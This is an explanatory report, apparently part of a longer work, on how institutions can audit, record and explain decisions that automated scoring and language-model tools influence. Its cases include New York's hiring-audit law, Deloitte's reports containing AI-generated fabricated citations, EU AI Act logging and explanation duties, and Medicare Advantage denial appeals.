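A test that hides the software's output from reviewers also has to specify what it hides. If it removes the score but leaves the claim in a queue for likely refusals, it measures only part of the software's influence. Reviewers who have used the software for years may also have learned its patterns, in which case they will partly follow it even without seeing its output.

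The university admissions experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on a simple correlation between scores and decisions. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores officers saw. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, so an auditor who looked only at that correlation might have concluded that the score was deciding who got in.

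This is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that it had no influence. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Officers admitted about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so the data are compatible with the higher score raising an applicant's chances of admission by about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues used two models of similar accuracy because they considered it unethical to deliberately show officers worse scores for some applicants. Other institutions could copy this design to test whether a different score changes the decision, but it can't show whether officers would decide differently if they saw no score.

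Withholding an output is unethical when there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm and staff have no adequate substitute. A hospital that depends on sepsis alerts shouldn't switch them off for randomly chosen patients to test how nurses perform without them. Where there is time, an auditor can instead compare the judgments reviewers make before seeing the output with their final decisions. Everyone still benefits from the software, although reviewers may put less effort into a first judgment that doesn't count.

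Withholding the AI's output is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether it helps. Showing the output can also be unethical. If an early check finds that most of the additional denials it leads to are wrong, the agency should end the experiment and stop showing the output to anyone.

### Searching what the software discarded

Institutions need a different test for cases that never reach a reviewer, and litigation lawyers already use one. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too big to read. Software ranks the documents, and the legal team discards the ones that rank low. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

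Suppose the team discards 100,000 documents, and 6 of the 1,500 it samples are relevant. That is 0.4%, so it has missed about 400. If it had already found 2,000 relevant documents, its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+400}\approx 83\%$$

The team could truthfully say that 99.6% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, even though it missed one relevant document in six, possibly including an email that would have settled the case. The one-in-six estimate is rough because it depends on just six documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 150 to 870 missed documents, which puts recall between 70% and 93%.

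The same test is much harder to apply to payments, because suspicious ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of the hypothetical bank's 10 million monthly payments are suspicious but triggered no alert. A random sample of 1,500 would have about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of them. If the bank found none, it could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 20,000 payments were suspicious.

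The bank can learn more from the 3,000 alerts that its software closed because of low scores. If analysts investigate 300 of these and find 6 that deserved a report, the software has wrongly closed about 60. The bank reported 100 alerts that month, so even if its analysts missed nothing, it caught only about 63% of the alerts that deserved a report. It should also sample some payments that triggered no alert, because reviewing alerts can't reveal suspicious payments that the software never flagged.

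Hospitals have an easier task. In Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's second sepsis model, about 2% of the University of Michigan's patients below the threshold developed sepsis, so a sample of 1,500 of their records would include about 30 cases. But reviewing old records can help only future patients, and the records may not show sepsis if nobody ordered the tests. If a nurse also examined five randomly chosen unflagged patients a day, about three of the 150 seen each month would develop sepsis at the same 2% rate, and some might get treatment sooner.

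### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So whether the law applies depends on how much the tool decides, but employers don't have to measure this. An employer that says its recruiters give a score little weight could check by hiding the score from them in some cases, but in practice it can make the claim without checking.

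Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different legal duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not to one that gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each.

For *Null Compliance (2024)*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions (2024)* cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. These low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

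Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. If it shows that a tool disadvantages a group, it could help somebody sue under federal discrimination law, even though the audit law itself doesn't forbid such a tool. A lawsuit may be a bigger risk than the audit law's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

The published audits have problems of their own. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one auditor had tested a tool with randomly generated applicant scores. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include little or no data on the publishing employer's own use of the tool. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants.

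For tools that score candidates, auditors have to compare how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The audit would show equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, men are three times as likely to get an interview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the tool alone can't show whether recruiters follow its advice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems (2024)* would add checks on governance and risk assessment. These checks are an improvement, but good governance documents don't prove that recruiters read the applications.

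The city's enforcement did little to make up for these gaps. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

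The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The comptroller's staff tested the complaints system with what were in effect seeded cases. They called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Candidates would also struggle to complain about a tool they don't know the employer uses. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) therefore warns employers that little visible enforcement doesn't mean low risk.

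The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It has also gained a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The division's staff could run an elusion test on the law by inspecting the hiring software of a random sample of employers that have published no audit. Without a check like this, the department couldn't tell from a rise in published audits whether fewer employers were wrongly deciding that the law didn't cover them.

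The city has the same difficulty with its own software. It relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026), and a spokesperson said this year's report listed a record number. But in August 2026 the comptroller found that agencies still weren't reporting their tools clearly and didn't agree on what counts as AI, Smart Cities Dive reports.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose the tools but not to audit them. It also allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their tools. However, disclosure depends on whether a tool's output was a "substantial factor" in the decision, and employers will be the first to judge that.

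### Who should audit, and what should follow

Nobody who runs the unit under review, chose its software or benefits from the savings should audit it. Houston's quality division is separate from the laboratory's sections and reports directly to senior management. The separation isn't complete, because managers in the firearms section make their own section's test evidence and judge the results. Banks already have independent validators for their models and could ask them to test how staff use the models too.

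An internal team can do the regular measurements, but an outside auditor should repeat some of them every year on cases it selects itself. The outside auditor also needs to be independent of its client. New York employers hire their own auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that graded tools as having "passed" various standards, but they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The tools may all have been good, or clients may not have published the audits that their tools failed. A regulator could remove this doubt by choosing the auditor and requiring publication whatever the result.

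To measure who decides, auditors need access to all cases, including those that no person reviewed. They also need to see each output as the reviewer saw it and be allowed to plant test cases and hide outputs. They don't necessarily need the source code, which can help explain why a score is wrong but can't show whether anyone would have noticed the error.

The agency should decide what counts as a bad result before it sees any results. The figures below are examples, and an agency whose mistakes can make someone lose their home or health should set stricter ones.

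| Measure | How often | Result that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Monthly | Long files take no longer than short ones | Watch reviewers at work and cut their caseload |
| Seeded test cases | 60 a quarter | Reviewers catch 42 or fewer | Recheck that quarter's accepted outputs |
| Random withholding, where ethical | Before launch and after major updates | Most of the added denials are wrong | Stop showing the output and reopen the denials |
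| Elusion test | Quarterly | Estimated recall falls below 80% | Change the cut-off and search the discarded cases again |

The limit of 42 allows for chance. If reviewers still catch 80% of errors, they will score 42 or lower in only about 4% of quarters. If their true catch rate has fallen to 60%, the test will detect it about 96% of the time.

Each result also needs a named person who must act on it by a fixed date. New York's department had a formal workbook for its reviews and an arrangement to get help from the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that the comptroller said the department's staff used neither when deciding whether companies might have broken the law.

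## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

An auditor can examine the output a reviewer saw only if somebody saved it. Most case files hold the evidence and the final letter but little about what software did in between. The file on the refused disability claim would contain 140 pages of medical notes and a letter signed by an officer. Anyone who opened the file a year later would assume that the officer had read the notes and found that they didn't support the claim.

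A record is good enough if someone who didn't work on the case, such as an auditor, a judge or a new manager, can use it to establish what the officer saw, what the software left out, what it produced, what changed afterwards and why. That person shouldn't need help from the people who handled the case, because they may have forgotten it or left.

### A completed record

The record for that claim might look like this. The details are invented.

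| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source documents | 37 documents, 140 pages, received 2 March, with a version number for each |
| Score | 0.74, from scoring model 3.2 |
| Threshold in force | 0.70, approved by the benefits director on 10 January |
| Retrieved for the summary | The ten top-ranked documents, including a GP's note from last June (page 31) |
| Excluded | 27 documents, including a specialist's letter from February (page 118, ranked 11th) |
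| Summary and draft letter | Exact text of both, from language model 5.1 with prompt version 12 |
| What the officer opened | The summary and the draft, but not the notes |
| Time spent | 7 minutes on 13 March |
| Officer's changes | One date corrected in the letter |
| Officer's reason | "Walks 200 metres unaided, so does not meet the mobility condition" |
| Outcome | Refused on 13 March |
| Later changes | Reversed on 20 May, because the specialist's letter says she can now walk only 40 metres |

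This record shows that the officer never opened the specialist's letter, and that the summary couldn't have reflected it because the software used only ten documents. With an ordinary file, the stranger might think that she had read the letter and disagreed with it. The officer should still have looked at the notes, but whoever set the ten-document limit is also responsible for the mistake. The agency can also search its records for other refusals in which a specialist's letter ranked 11th or lower, and reopen those claims without waiting for people to appeal.

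The agency has to save the summary itself as well as the model and prompt versions, because language models can produce different text from the same input and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks about the decision. The versions help the agency find other claims that went through the same process.

A bank needs similar entries for an alert that software closes. If no analyst looked at the alert, the entry for the reviewer should be "none", even if an analyst is nominally in charge of the queue.

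An institution can test its records before anyone sues. It could give 20 finished records to someone from another office, ask them to work out what happened in each case, and compare their answers with what the officers remember.

### Tracing a summary to its sources

The officer's reason repeats a statement from the summary, so the stranger would next look for the source of that statement. Each statement in a summary should link to the passage it is based on, and somebody has to read that passage, because a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the statement. Here the link leads to the GP's note, which supports the statement that the claimant walks 200 metres unaided. But the GP wrote the note nine months before the decision, and the summary presents the information as current.

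Some tools write a sentence first and then look for a source that resembles it, so a link doesn't prove that the software used the linked passage to write the sentence. The reader can still check the sentence against the source.

Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. To find omissions in this claim, the checker could search all 37 documents for evidence on each condition for the allowance, such as walking or washing. The search would find the specialist's letter, and the checker could then see whether the summary reflects the most recent evidence on each condition.

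Checking the links takes much less time than searching for omissions. If the summary makes 12 statements and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking the links takes six minutes. A full search for omissions could take as long as the 80 minutes an officer needs to read the notes and write a decision. An agency could therefore check the links in every refusal and search for omissions in a sample. It could also show officers the list of excluded documents. An officer who sees that the summary left out a specialist's letter from February can open it in a minute.

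### The PROV model

Institutions can search and combine such records more easily if their systems describe events in the same way. The *PROV Primer* introduces PROV, a standard for this that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity uses entities or generates new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity.

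The draft letter and the corrected letter count as two entities because an entity's aspects are fixed. PROV connects everything with a small set of relations.

| PROV relation | Example from the refused claim |
|---|---|
| used | The summarising step used the GP's note |
| wasGeneratedBy | The summary came from the summarising step |
| wasDerivedFrom | The signed letter came from the draft |
| wasAssociatedWith | The officer was responsible for the signing |
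| actedOnBehalfOf | The officer acted for the agency |

The stranger can start at the signed letter and follow these relations back to the GP's note. He won't find the specialist's letter, because the summarising step never used it. To make the omission visible, the agency has to record the ranking as a separate activity, which used all 37 documents and generated a ranked list. The stranger can then compare that list with the ten documents behind the summary.

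PROV also allows software to be an agent, so a record could accurately name the language model as the only agent behind the summary. That record wouldn't show who should answer for a mistake, so the agency should also record which official the software was acting for.

### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, the review examined whether the rules in the department's IT system could be traced back to law and policy. Deloitte's report, which cost about A$440,000, cited sources that don't exist.

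Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that a department official checked the footnotes three days before the final report was due. She sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included several broken links. None of the footnotes she flagged cited the invented works. Checking for broken links couldn't have caught an invented book cited without a web address.

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that Deloitte's report for the Australian government credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors in the report's 237 pages, according to the Associated Press story *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet.

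When a journalist asked about the references on 22 August 2025, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out an invented quotation in the report's account of *Amato*, the 2019 Robodebt case. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, which has no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this the more serious error, because the department was relying on the report to judge whether it was following the law.

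In a letter of 2 September, released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte explained that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to complete and format citations. They had also asked an AI tool to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The prompt and the response would show whether the tool invented the quotation or whether it was already in the summary. Deloitte didn't include them in its letter, and said that it hosts MyAssist privately to keep them confidential. The Australian Financial Review, in a story copied in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), later cited an unnamed source who said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about incorrect use of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, which said that the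 AI tools had produced the faulty citations.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Deloitte had told DEWR what caused the errors. Deloitte's letter said it had. In a reply released in a second set of papers, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised but had never mentioned AI as the cause. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it on the citations without following its own policy on telling clients. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed.

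The first version cited Crawford's nonexistent book six times, for different pages. In its corrections, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. It also proposed replacing an invented article on social security with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner. Karp, of the Australian Financial Review, reported that the reissued version contained new citation errors, and that two academics doubted whether their work was relevant to the statements it was now cited for. If Deloitte chose sources to fit sentences it had already written, the new footnotes don't reliably show how it reached its conclusions. The department published another corrected version in February 2026.

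Deloitte says that none of this affected its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. Deloitte may well be right, since much of the review concerned computer code, and a bad footnote doesn't make an analysis of code wrong. But readers can't easily confirm this, because they relied on the footnotes to check the legal part of the argument.

Western Australia's government had a similar problem in 2026 with a A$166,000 Deloitte report on merging universities. The report also contained invented references, and UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* describes a link that still had ChatGPT metadata in its web address. One scenario gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Deloitte called the errors minor, and the government said it had been told they didn't change the report's findings. The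 state still suspended the firm from most of its public-sector contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its performance in use. The Act lists minimum log entries only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, and not for others such as a system that scores benefit claims. Logs for those remote identification systems must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

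Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the institutions that use their systems to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. These duties start in December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here, at the same time as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

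Six months is short for a contested decision. If the agency deleted its logs six months after refusing the claim on 13 March, a tribunal hearing an appeal the following January couldn't see them. The agency should keep the logs at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed and any appeal has ended. If the supplier holds the logs, the agency's contractual right to export its data has to cover them too.

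*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs fall short of what Article 12 requires when people and AI work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The log for the refused claim would contain the score and the summary but might not show that the officer never opened the notes. No court has yet tested this reading of the law, but an institution that wants to know who decides needs to record such details whether or not the Act requires it.

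Technical standards could make the duty more precise. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment, so neither was finished. The European committee responsible for prEN 18229-1 has adopted a broader standard on how organisations manage AI, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), but it cannot replace a specification of what to log.

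### What records can't show

Even a complete record shows what people did, not what they were thinking. If the officer had opened the specialist's letter, the log still wouldn't show whether she understood it.

Her written reason is also weak evidence of why she refused the claim. She may have decided to sign before she looked for a reason. A language model can write a plausible reason for either outcome in seconds, so the record should show who or what wrote the reason and when. The agency can also compare reasons across files. If 60 refusals contain the same sentence, the officers probably didn't arrive at it independently.

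Fuller records also intrude more on people's privacy. The claimant's medical notes shouldn't end up in a second database that developers and auditors can browse. The agency can reduce this risk by linking the record to documents in the case file instead of copying them, but it then has to preserve those exact versions for as long as it keeps the record. Officers have a claim to privacy too, since a log of every page they open can easily become a tool for disciplining them. The Australian department released its Deloitte emails with most names blacked out, so the public can read what the two sides wrote but often can't tell who wrote it.

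Suppliers may refuse to hand over prompts or model details because they consider them trade secrets. The court in *Lokken* protected nH Predict's source code but not the documents about its use. An outsider can learn a lot about a decision without the code if the institution has saved the inputs, the outputs and what the reviewer opened. The contract should therefore give the institution the right to keep those records and show them to a court or regulator.

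Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, can also prevent part of a record from being disclosed. If an agency's lawyer comments on a refusal before the officer signs it, the agency may be entitled to withhold those comments. It should store them separately and note in the main record when it took legal advice, so that it can disclose the rest without giving up the privilege.

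## Notice, explanation and appeal

The woman whose disability claim the agency refused could find the mistake in her file faster than an auditor could. She knows that a specialist wrote about her in February, so she would notice at once that the agency had relied on an older note. But she gets only a letter, not the agency's record, so her chance of correcting the mistake depends on what is in the letter, how long she has to respond and who reads her response.

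### A notice she can use

She first needs to know that software was involved. Otherwise she will assume the officer read the specialist's letter and disagreed with it, and she may see no point in sending it again. She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute, the evidence behind them, a deadline she can meet, and a reviewer who doesn't start from the first result. The table compares two versions of the refusal.

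| What she needs | Useless notice | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the software | "We followed our standard procedures." | "Software flagged your claim for refusal and summarised your medical notes. The officer read the summary, not the notes." |
| Reasons | "You do not meet the conditions." | "You can walk 200 metres unaided. The limit for this allowance is 50 metres." |
| Evidence | "We considered all available information." | "We relied on your GP's note from last June. The summary left out the 27 documents listed overleaf." |
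| Deadline | "Time limits apply." | "Appeal by 30 April by phone, online or by post. You can send evidence later." |
| Independent reviewer | "Our team will look at your case again." | "Someone who has not seen the score, the summary or this decision will read your full file." |

An agency could send the useless version unchanged to every claimant it refuses. The usable version lets the claimant find the specialist's letter in the list and point out the omission by phone.

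Giving people specific reasons can help them cheat, and the Home Office made this argument for keeping IPIC's rules secret. The concern is reasonable for fraud-detection rules but weak for a walking limit that a doctor has to confirm.

The notice also has to explain clearly where to appeal. In November 2026 a federal judge in Washington state refused to dismiss a dental provider's lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Adlin (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Can't Toss Dental Co.'s $5M Reimbursement Suit* that the judge held the provider could not be faulted for skipping remedies that UnitedHealth had never clearly set out. The case isn't about AI, but the same reasoning could help a patient who received a vague denial letter.

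### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment, although the information it later gave her suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, because it had neither given her "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing this finding asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

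On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22) that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she can understand. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

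Suppose the agency told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. If she had actually lived there for six years, she would know that the agency had the wrong data. But often any of several changes would reverse a result, and the agency could mention only the least embarrassing one. It might not tell her that she would also have passed with a different postcode.

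The word "actually" matters too. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* says that if the real profiling differed from the result the agency gave CK, the agency must explain the real profiling. She needs that explanation to contest the decision. A plausible reason a language model writes afterwards would therefore not be enough unless it described how the agency reached the result.

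A company can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming trade secrecy. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. This compromise is sensible but slow. The CJEU took almost three years to answer the questions it received in March 2022 in a dispute over a phone contract.

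### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

CK relied on a right that covers automated decisions, so an institution whose staff properly review each case could argue that it owes no such explanation. That argument would not work under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which applies even if a person makes the decision, as long as it is based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the institution for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

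A person can ask for an explanation only if they know about the system, so Article 26 separately requires an institution to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to a new decision. An institution that, like the bank in the SCHUFA case, bought a score from someone else may also struggle to explain it. And if a tool only shortens medical notes and its supplier successfully argues that it isn't high-risk, neither article applies.

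Like the Act's other high-risk duties, Article 86 probably won't help most people before December 2027.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must normally notify her within 30 days. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or software decided, so she doesn't have to prove which it was.

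Under Regulation B, a lender that denies credit can't just tell the applicant that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant might find it odd.

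The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 25 | 40 |
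| Income | 30 | 35 | 45 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she loses most on her use of existing credit (30 points). Compared with all applicants, she loses most on her time in the job (25 points). Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore give her different main reasons, and both could comply. With a more complex model, factors may not have separate points, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed.

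Regulation B requires less detail than the CJEU does. A lender can give "length of employment" as its reason for refusing a loan without explaining that the applicant's was too short or how long would have been enough. If the lender used a credit report, however, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. She can then check much of the evidence, though neither law requires the lender to reconsider the loan.

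### Appeals over nursing-facility admissions

These laws help people understand a refusal, but they don't show how often an appeal would succeed. Some of the best recent figures on this come from Medicare Advantage, where a patient usually needs the insurer's approval to move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers prior authorization requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

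UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of all the requests, including some for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, so it issued well over half of all denials. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* blames algorithms for naviHealth's overturn rate. LeadingAge represents non-profit care providers for older people. But UnitedHealth says reviewers stopped running nH Predict reports on admission requests in May 2023, about a year before the denials behind that rate. If so, the rate reflects decisions by naviHealth's reviewers and physicians, not that tool. That is hardly reassuring, because the denials were overturned despite the physician review that UnitedHealth describes.

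Insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought these patients could return to their nursing home and have less intensive therapy there. Others argued that severely impaired patients couldn't take a meaningful part in daily therapy. Both reasons could be right for particular patients, but less intensive therapy also saves the insurer money.

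### What the overturn rate proves

*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a reposted MedPage Today article, gives the numbers behind these percentages. Insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests. Patients and providers appealed 2,445 of those denials, and insurers reversed 2,313, or about 17% of all denials.

The other 11,055 denials are the problem. Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appealed, $v$ the share of appeals that succeeded, and $w$ the share of unappealed denials that the insurer should also have reversed. If the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that they should have reversed is

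$$av+(1-a)w$$

Here $a$ is about 0.18 and $v$ about 0.95, but nobody knows $w$.

| Unappealed denials that insurers should have reversed | All denials that insurers should have reversed |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 95% | 95% |
| All | 99% |

The true share is 95% only if appealed denials were typical of all denials. As with the 90% figure in *Lokken*, strong cases may be overrepresented among appeals, which would make the true share lower. But Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes callers to the center's helpline who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for one, and these difficulties have little to do with whether they need care.

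In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court considered reversal rates that ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. The court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive.

To estimate $w$, somebody has to reopen unappealed cases. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points. According to Healthcare Dive, OIG's investigators acknowledged that they can't tell from their current data whether denials were inappropriate. OIG plans an in-depth review of some case files. It also wants CMS, which administers Medicare, to collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation.

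The problem extends beyond nursing facilities. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests for all kinds of care that year. People appealed only 11.5% of these denials, so about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

### Why insurers reverse their denials

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer overturns the denial, the reversal counts against the insurer's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial themselves rather than send it to independent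 review, especially if they expect few people to appeal.

The same incentive exists for more intensive facilities, yet HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports much lower overturn rates for them, 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Fear of outside review therefore can't be the whole explanation. But those stays also cost more, which gives insurers more reason to defend the denials. KFF puts the average Medicare payment at $43,000 for a long-term care hospital and $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility.

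UnitedHealth's figures fit KFF's explanation best. The company received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals, about 1,030, and overturned its original decision in 99.7% of them, upholding only about three. That looks more like a policy of conceding appeals than a fresh judgment of each case, though it could also mean that the first reviews were very poor. The other insurers still overturned about 91%, so UnitedHealth alone doesn't account for the high overall rate.

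Insurers have a different explanation. Their trade group, AHIP, objects that OIG didn't separate medical refusals from administrative ones, such as those for missing documents, and says that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider sends the missing information on appeal (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Insurers also point out that the data are two years old and that they have dropped many authorisation requirements since then.

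AHIP's point about documents is fair, and OIG's figures can't disprove it. But if missing documents explain most reversals, many of the people who didn't appeal may have lost care over a document that somebody could have sent. A notice naming the document or a phone call before the denial would have helped them.

If KFF is right, patients with the same medical needs get different results depending on whether they object, while if AHIP is right, the result depends on whether someone notices that information is missing from the file. Either would be a reason not to rely on people ill enough to need nursing care to request a review.

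### Second reviews that nobody has to request

Medicare Advantage already has one automatic review, but a patient reaches it only if she makes the first appeal. The Medicare Rights Center wants some claims to move up automatically. If the 19 insurers in the OIG study gave each of their 13,500 monthly denials a second review of half an hour, they would need 6,750 hours a month, or about 45 full-time reviewers in total. naviHealth alone has about 122 physicians. The first reviewers might take less care if they knew that someone else would check their work, so insurers would have to track whose denials the second reviewers reverse.

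A representative can help the patient in the meantime. Some insurers ask hospitals to hand denial notices to patients. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) suggests that when hospitals do this, they also have the patient sign a form that lets the hospital appeal for her. The hospital has its own interest in the result because it needs the bed, but this will often match the patient's interest.

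### Payment during the appeal

Appeals over nursing-facility admissions took about six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Patients usually wait in hospital, where they may have to pay a daily charge and can lose strength without rehabilitation, and even a successful appeal can't undo these harms.

For someone who already receives a benefit, the simplest protection is to keep paying it until the appeal ends. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments could be stopped, but in *Mathews* it didn't require one for disability benefits, partly because they didn't depend on financial need. An institution can choose to do more than the law requires.

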